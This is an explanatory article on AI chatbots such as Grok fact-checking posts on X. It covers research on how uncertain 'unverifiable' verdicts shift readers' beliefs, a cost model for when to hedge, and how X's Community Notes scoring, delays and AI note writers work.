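A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas DeVerna's team found that an unsure verdict raised belief in them. It lowered trust 63% as much as a correct denial did in the first study and 78% as much in the second. In the first study it also lowered trust in true headlines, by about two thirds as much as a wrong denial did, but in the second, trust in true headlines rose slightly.

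The disagreement may come from what each chatbot appeared to have done. ChatGPT 3.5 said that it had no information, which gave readers no evidence about the claim. GPT-5.1 had visibly searched the news, so readers could take "Unverifiable" to mean that it had looked and found nothing. They may then mistakenly treat a failed search as evidence that the event didn't happen, as Grok seems to have done with Minab.

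He and colleagues offer other explanations, including their more recent headlines and their use of a live chatbot instead of screenshots. The unverifiable rows come from the small share of headlines the chatbot couldn't settle, and some of the changes weren't statistically significant. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from thinking about a headline again.

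### Whether the bot's politics matter

He and colleagues built two versions of their chatbot. One searched left-leaning outlets and wrote from a left-leaning point of view, and the other did the same for the right. Participants used both versions in the first study but chose one in the second, where 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

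The bot's politics made little difference. In the first study, when the bot correctly rated a headline "True" and the headline was uncomfortable for the reader's side, trust rose less among readers who saw the bot as politically distant. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

A bot with a well-known name may divide readers more. In the preregistered experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from language models made beliefs more accurate, with effects comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers named the model, responses to Grok split along party lines, but responses to Perplexity did not. Grok's replies on X always carry its name, so the split is the more realistic result.

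A reputation for bias can weaken a chatbot's influence even when people talk to it at length. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive.

Republicans don't seem to object to AI fact-checks in general. In an experiment described by USAPP (2025), the London School of Economics' blog on American politics, 1,450 Republicans saw a simulated social media feed in which posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Fact-check labels reduced engagement with the posts, and labels attributed to AI worked best. The simulated feed is closer to X than a list of headlines is, but the experiment did not test labels with uncertain verdicts.

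### Tone, percentages and reasons

A hedge can be worded in many ways, and these four give the reader increasing amounts of information:

- **A bare "unsure":** "I'm not sure whether the bridge collapsed."
- **A probability:** "There is about a 60% chance that the bridge collapsed."
- **A reason:** "I'm unsure because every post I found uses the same photo."
- **What is missing:** "The photo doesn't show which bridge this is, and the road authority hasn't commented. A second photo or a closure notice would help to settle it."

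None of the experiments discussed here compares all four, and none tests an uncertain public reply to someone else's question. In most, people work privately with a chatbot, often with time and tools to check its answer. The experiments still help test some assumptions about how hedges work.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 people factual claims and statements of opinion, and varied the tone and detail of the AI's answers. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when its answer included phrases such as "I'm not sure". Across all tones, this happened in 19.3% of trials. The figure fell to 12.2% when measured against the position participants thought the AI had taken, which means that many participants had misread the answer.

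The AI's factual answers in that experiment were always correct, so a hedge could only weaken good information. The experiment can't show whether the same wording would have protected people from a wrong answer. But it suggests that a hedged verdict that leans one way should state plainly which way, because otherwise some readers will think it leans the other way.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and asked them to either use each verdict or say that more research was needed. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the system's stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was lower. So people do respond to a number, but they may misread it. One claim came with the verdict "False" and 31% certainty, which a reader might reasonably take as a 69% chance that the claim was true. But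 the researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model divided its probability between the two answers, so the 31% was not the chance that the claim was false.

People disagree about what a confidence figure means. In eight interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), by Warren, Eser and colleagues, some chatbot users read it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview. A public reply should therefore attach the number to the claim, as in "about a 60% chance that the bridge collapsed", instead of ending with "confidence: 60%".

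The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans, comparing confidence labels, percentages, source labels, and sources combined with confident or doubtful wording. These slightly affected how people judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. A hedge may therefore do little to protect a chatbot's reputation after a mistake. But most bystanders on X never learn whether a verdict was correct, so the small initial effect is more relevant to them.

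In the experiment with 208 people, readers who were told why the bot was unsure checked the evidence less often than those who saw only its verdict and certainty score. They opened all the evidence 55% of the time, compared with 83% for the group without reasons. A third group, which was given reasons for the verdict instead, did so 57% of the time. The three groups were about equally willing to use the AI's verdict, including when it was wrong.

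*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar drop in checking. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people also saw a single uncertainty score, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted. A control group saw only the answers.

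| Measure | No uncertainty shown | One overall score | Score for each step | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

People who saw a score for each step clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web less. Highlighting uncertain words as a warning made people more likely to agree with the chatbot. None of the formats made people's answers significantly more accurate.

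In both experiments, people who checked less did about as well as those who checked more, so the extra detail may have replaced some of the need to look things up. But these results weaken the argument that informative hedges are valuable because they send readers to the evidence. Warren and Shklovski's team put the evidence one click away in the same window, and they note that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Bystanders scrolling through X will probably check even less, so the reply itself has to include the useful information.

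### A hedge whose cost depends on the truth

DeVerna's team and He's team both found that a hedge can affect true and false claims differently, so the single cost h has to be split in two. Let hT be the cost of hedging on a true claim and hF the cost of hedging on a false one. With p, A (wrong affirmation) and B (wrong denial) as before, the expected cost of a hedge is:

p × hT + (1 − p) × hF

Comparing this with the cost of each verdict gives new thresholds, provided that a hedge costs less than an error on the same claim:

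- Say "true" when p is above (A − hF) ÷ (A − hF + hT).
- Say "false" when p is below hF ÷ (B − hT + hF).

For the bridge, A = 5 and B = 10. Suppose a vague hedge has a penalty of 1 if the bridge really fell and 2 if it didn't, because some readers take the hedge as support for the rumor. The bot should then say "true" when the probability that the bridge fell is above 0.75 and "false" when it is below 2/11, or about 0.18. This narrows the range in which it should hedge, which was 0.10–0.80.

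Now suppose a more informative hedge does 1 unit of harm in either case, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the rumor without denying it.

| p | Cost of "true" | Cost of "false" | Cost of a vague hedge | Cost of an informative hedge | Best reply if hedges are vague | Best reply if hedges are informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.25 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.00 | "False" | Hedge |
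| 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Hedge | Hedge |
| 0.78 | 1.10 | 7.80 | 1.22 | 1.00 | "True" | Hedge |

At p = 0.15, a bot that can only hedge vaguely minimizes expected harm by saying "false", even though it will deny a real collapse about one time in seven. A better hedge avoids that risk and lowers the expected harm from 1.50 to 1.00. So evidence that hedges mislead readers is a reason to give more verdicts only if xAI can't improve the hedges.

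The argument assumes that extra information makes a hedge less harmful on false claims without making it more harmful on true ones. He's results cast doubt on the second part. We can roughly estimate the harm from their table by measuring the gap between trust after each reply and trust after a correct verdict.

| Cost in points of trust | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong affirmation (A) | 1.23 | 1.12 |
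| Wrong denial (B) | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| "Unverifiable" on a true headline (hT) | 1.56 | 0.90 |
| "Unverifiable" on a false headline (hF) | 0.29 | 0.19 |

In both studies, hedging did far more harm on true headlines than on false ones, the reverse of the bridge example. Hedging is worthwhile at some value of p only if hT/B + hF/A is less than 1. The sum is 1.06 in the first study, so the bot should never hedge. It is 0.60 in the second, where the bot should hedge when p is between about 0.14 and 0.51.

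These figures shouldn't be used to set thresholds, because they measure trust in headlines rather than harm, and because the chatbot gave each verdict on a different mix of headlines. But readers in the first study lost trust in true headlines even though the chatbot in He's research explained its "Unverifiable" verdicts and named its sources, which made its hedges informative by most standards.

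If that pattern is general, informative hedges are justified in far fewer cases. Suppose an informative hedge causes a loss of 2 when the claim is true and 1 when it is false, while a vague hedge causes a loss of 1 when the claim is true and 2 when it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected loss is 1 + p for the informative hedge and 2 − p for the vague one, so the informative hedge is better only when the claim is more likely false than true.

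A hedge might avoid this problem by telling readers how much the missing evidence counts against a claim. The suggested reply about Minab did so by mentioning Iran's internet shutdown. For the supposed explosion in Peshawar, a bot could point out that local reporters would normally have covered it by now. The bot would acknowledge missing confirmation in both replies, but the first should make readers less doubtful of the claim and the second more doubtful.

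Researchers could test this with claims that were unresolved when people first asked about them and have since proved true or false. They would show each claim in a copy of an X thread, randomly assign one of the four wordings or no reply, and ask bystanders what they believe and whether they would share the post. Only some of the threads would carry Grok's name. Informative hedges would lose their advantage if they left belief in the false claims as high as a bare "unsure" did, or if they lowered belief in the true claims enough to cancel the benefit.

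## Community Notes: withholding until raters agree

By default, X hides Community Notes, the corrections that its users write and rate, from ordinary users. According to X, a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. Grok usually answers in about a minute, while a note can wait for hours, and most notes never appear.

### How X scores a note

Twitter launched the program in 2021 as Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a group of like-minded raters could easily arrange. In February 2022 Twitter switched to the model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that a person u will give a note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

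predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the leniency of this rater.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
- **iₙ** is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's score.

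The model has no data on which party a rater supports. It infers positions from who has agreed with whom, by choosing the values that best fit all the ratings. The fitting also penalizes large values, and the penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 compared with 0.03). The model therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining support can raise the note's own term, iₙ.

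X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note was rated "not helpful" if iₙ was −0.08 or lower, and notes in between needed more ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still gives 0.40 as the display threshold. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives a second condition, that fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

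Suppose a post says that the mayor closed a bridge "to punish drivers", and three notes on it each get ten ratings. Let μ be 0.2, and suppose every rater has average leniency (iᵤ = 0), with the mayor's supporters at +1 and her opponents at −1.

| Invented note | "Helpful" ratings | Score iₙ | Position fₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor has always put safety first." | 10 of 10 supporters | 0.13 | 0.65 | Hidden |
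| "Only the mayor's enemies believe this. Inspectors found cracks." | 8 of 8 supporters, 0 of 2 opponents | 0.25 | 0.51 | Hidden |
| "Inspectors found cracks on Monday. Their report is linked here." | 4 of 5 supporters, 4 of 5 opponents | 0.52 | 0.00 | Displayed |

The scores come from fitting iₙ and fₙ to the ten ratings, counting the penalties once per rating and holding everything else fixed. X's system instead estimates all the values together.

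The note about the mayor's enemies and the note with the link both have 80% "helpful" ratings. But viewpoint almost completely explains the ratings of the note about the mayor's enemies. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.51 = 0.96 for a supporter and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.51 = −0.06 for an opponent, close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0. Viewpoint can't explain why both sides liked the note with the link, so that note gets a high score. Under the old 84% rule, Twitter would have displayed only the note praising the mayor.

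The stricter rule seems to select useful notes. In a survey by Wojcik's team, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. In a live test on Twitter, users who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. The researchers worked for Twitter, and an outside comparison is less clear. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, had ten people judge 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

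### The price of waiting

Wack and Warren matched X's public record of notes, as it stood in October 2026, to the 29,294 posts in their Grok sample.

| Status of the questioned post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No note written | 24,729 | 84.4% |
| Note written but none displayed | 3,597 | 12.3% |
| Note displayed | 968 | 3.3% |

The 3.3% figure understates the system's performance because many of the posts were accurate and needed no correction. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note, which is still very low, even allowing for Grok's mistakes. The figure rose to 11.1% when Wack and Warren weighted these posts by likes, because popular posts were somewhat more likely to have a displayed note.

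The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first user asked Grok about the post. Only 5.7% were already visible when that user asked, though 82.7% had appeared within a day of the question. On posts that received any note, the median first note was written half an hour after the question, so most of the delay seems to come from waiting for ratings.

By then, much of the damage may be done. Bertani and colleagues cite a half-life of about six hours for reposts on X. If reposting fades at a steady rate, a post has already had about 57% of its reposts after 7.3 hours, and more if some time passed before anyone asked Grok. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

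Readers can't tell why a post has no note, just as they can't tell why Grok hasn't replied. Some may assume that X has checked it and found nothing wrong. Wack and Warren point to a 2020 experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate.

### Notes that say a post is accurate

A contributor can classify a post as "not misleading" and explain why it is true, but X shows that note only to raters and never to the public. Wack and Warren checked the scoring code from August 2026 and found that both rules for promoting a note to display skip any note with this classification. The rules for rejecting notes still apply to it.

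X stopped giving any status to notes that verify a post as accurate in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the post didn't need a note. Later that year it restored every status except "helpful", which it says it plans to restore. The explanation fits the data poorly, because in 2022 raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their "not helpful" ratings of these notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading.

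Contributors still wrote 2,981 verifying notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, or 27.3% of all the notes there. Raters marked them "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post. Those are raw shares, so they don't show how many verifying notes would have reached the 0.40 threshold.

The rule leaves mistaken doubts about genuine posts uncorrected. On the day of the Minab strike, a contributor could have matched the video to satellite images and written a note under the original post, but readers who had seen Grok's answer, "Kabul, 2021," would never have seen the note. The contributor could instead have flagged Grok's false reply as misleading, but notes on replies are rarely displayed. Of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note.

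The risks of a visible "this is true" note justify careful wording and perhaps a higher threshold, but not hiding a note that both sides agree on. Such a note could lend authority to a post that has its facts right but misleads by leaving something out, and authors would have a strong motive to seek one for their own posts.

### What agreement is worth

The model measures whether people who usually disagree find a note helpful, but it has no information about whether the note is true. If supporters and opponents of the mayor all believed a forged inspection report, a note linking to it would still score 0.52.

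The opposite failure, hiding a correct note, is probably more common. The partisan note in the example was right about the cracks, and X would have hidden it. Better wording would sometimes solve this, but even a neutral, sourced correction can fail if one side dislikes the conclusion. In Wack and Warren's data, 20.2% of political posts received a note and 2.7% displayed one, or about one in seven of those with notes. For technology posts, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%, or about one in three. Some of the political notes surely deserved to fail, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

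Raters also have a reason to guess the outcome, because since September 2022 contributors have had to build a record of agreeing with final results before they may write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved toward the center. They interpret this as strategic conformity. Bertani and colleagues found a similar loss of polarization after the new scoring model arrived earlier in 2022, but they suggest that contributors had begun to look beyond their own side. Either behavior would move the raters' estimated positions toward the middle, so those positions can't show which interpretation is right.

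Outsiders can interfere with the ratings too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and became visible after about three hours. The author of the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it disappeared about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the disappearance, but a note, much like a chatbot's verdict, is easy to block because bad ratings from one side can be enough.

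### AI writers with human raters

Since 2025, X has let developers run AI accounts that write notes. The same human raters review these notes, which stay hidden until they pass. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, described the arrangement as "AI helping humans, with humans deciding", in a report reposted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of displayed notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Indicator found that just eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

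X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The bots and the volunteers choose different posts, so this gap doesn't show that AI writes better notes about the same posts. Quality also varies by bot. Among notes that got a final rating, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded overall, but the rates for two of the bots were only 31.6% and 46.2%.

AI writers have not made the system much faster. The median AI note took 6.0 hours to get its rating and the median human note 6.3, because both depend on the same volunteers for ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field test of one AI writer, found that the writer's notes typically arrived later than human ones. AI notes use the volunteers' time more efficiently, at 304 ratings for each displayed note compared with 908 for human notes.

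This arrangement protects readers from many of the errors Grok makes in public, because a bad AI note usually stays hidden. It cannot confirm true claims that people doubt, because X lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. It also gives a few anonymous developers a lot of influence over which posts get corrected.

### A provisional reply and a later note

Another hybrid would have Grok reply at once, mark the answer as provisional, and revise it if X displays a note. Wack and Warren's figures suggest that X would rarely display one.

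Grok called 9,785 of the posts true. If about 16% of those verdicts were wrong, as the comparison with Perplexity's Sonar suggested, Grok wrongly affirmed roughly 1,500 posts. X displayed 171 notes on 152 of the posts, and 98 of those notes said the central claim was false. Notes would therefore have given Grok a direct reason to withdraw at most 98 verdicts, equal to about 6% of the estimated errors. Another 64 notes objected to framing, missing context, outdated facts or a minor detail, so Grok would have to read each one and decide whether it affected the verdict.

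By the same comparison, around 1,900 of Grok's 9,257 "false" verdicts were wrong. Displayed notes would not have helped with these, because the display rule hides every note that could have contradicted them. Contributors had written notes verifying about 610 of the posts that Grok called false. X includes hidden notes in its public data, so Grok could use them as a reason to check again. It should examine the sources they link to, and not trust an unapproved note as it did with the MSNBC footage.

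A displayed note may not be final either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings jumped by 39.3% when a note became visible, and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. A bot that changed its verdict whenever a note appeared might have to change it back when the note disappeared, which is another reason to revise only for new evidence.

About 97% of the questioned posts had no displayed note, so the provisional reply would usually be the only one. It therefore has to meet the same standard of evidence as a final answer. Calling a verdict provisional doesn't justify posting it earlier if no correction is likely to follow.

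### Did Grok draw people away from Notes?

If people ask Grok instead of writing and rating notes, Community Notes, the slower check, may become even weaker. In a working paper that Indicator describes, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project participation without it. In the three months afterward, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

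That is suggestive, but the projection can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same months. Three months is also a short baseline for a program whose activity varies so much. Contributors may have been getting tired, and Indicator reported signs of that in October 2025. A few departures could matter a lot, because the top 1% of note writers have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suspected that chatbots were replacing them, but made no causal claim.

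Later figures don't show a collapse. In Wack and Warren's data, the yearly total fell from about 1.05 million notes in 2024 to 810,000 in 2025, then reached 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. AI writers probably account for much of the recovery. The R Street Institute counted a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from human contributors between September 2025 and March 2026, so any loss caused by Grok had probably leveled off by then.

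Bobek and colleagues found that Grok and Community Notes seldom covered the same posts, and consider the two complementary. But overlap could also be low because people use Grok instead of writing notes. Someone who would otherwise have written a note may ask Grok about the post, get an answer and move on, so the post appears only in Grok's record.

X could use Grok's usage limits to get better evidence on whether Grok replaces Community Notes. When demand is high, Grok now answers only paying subscribers. If it does replace notes, non-subscribers should write and rate more notes at those times than at similar times when Grok is open to everyone, while subscribers' activity should change much less.
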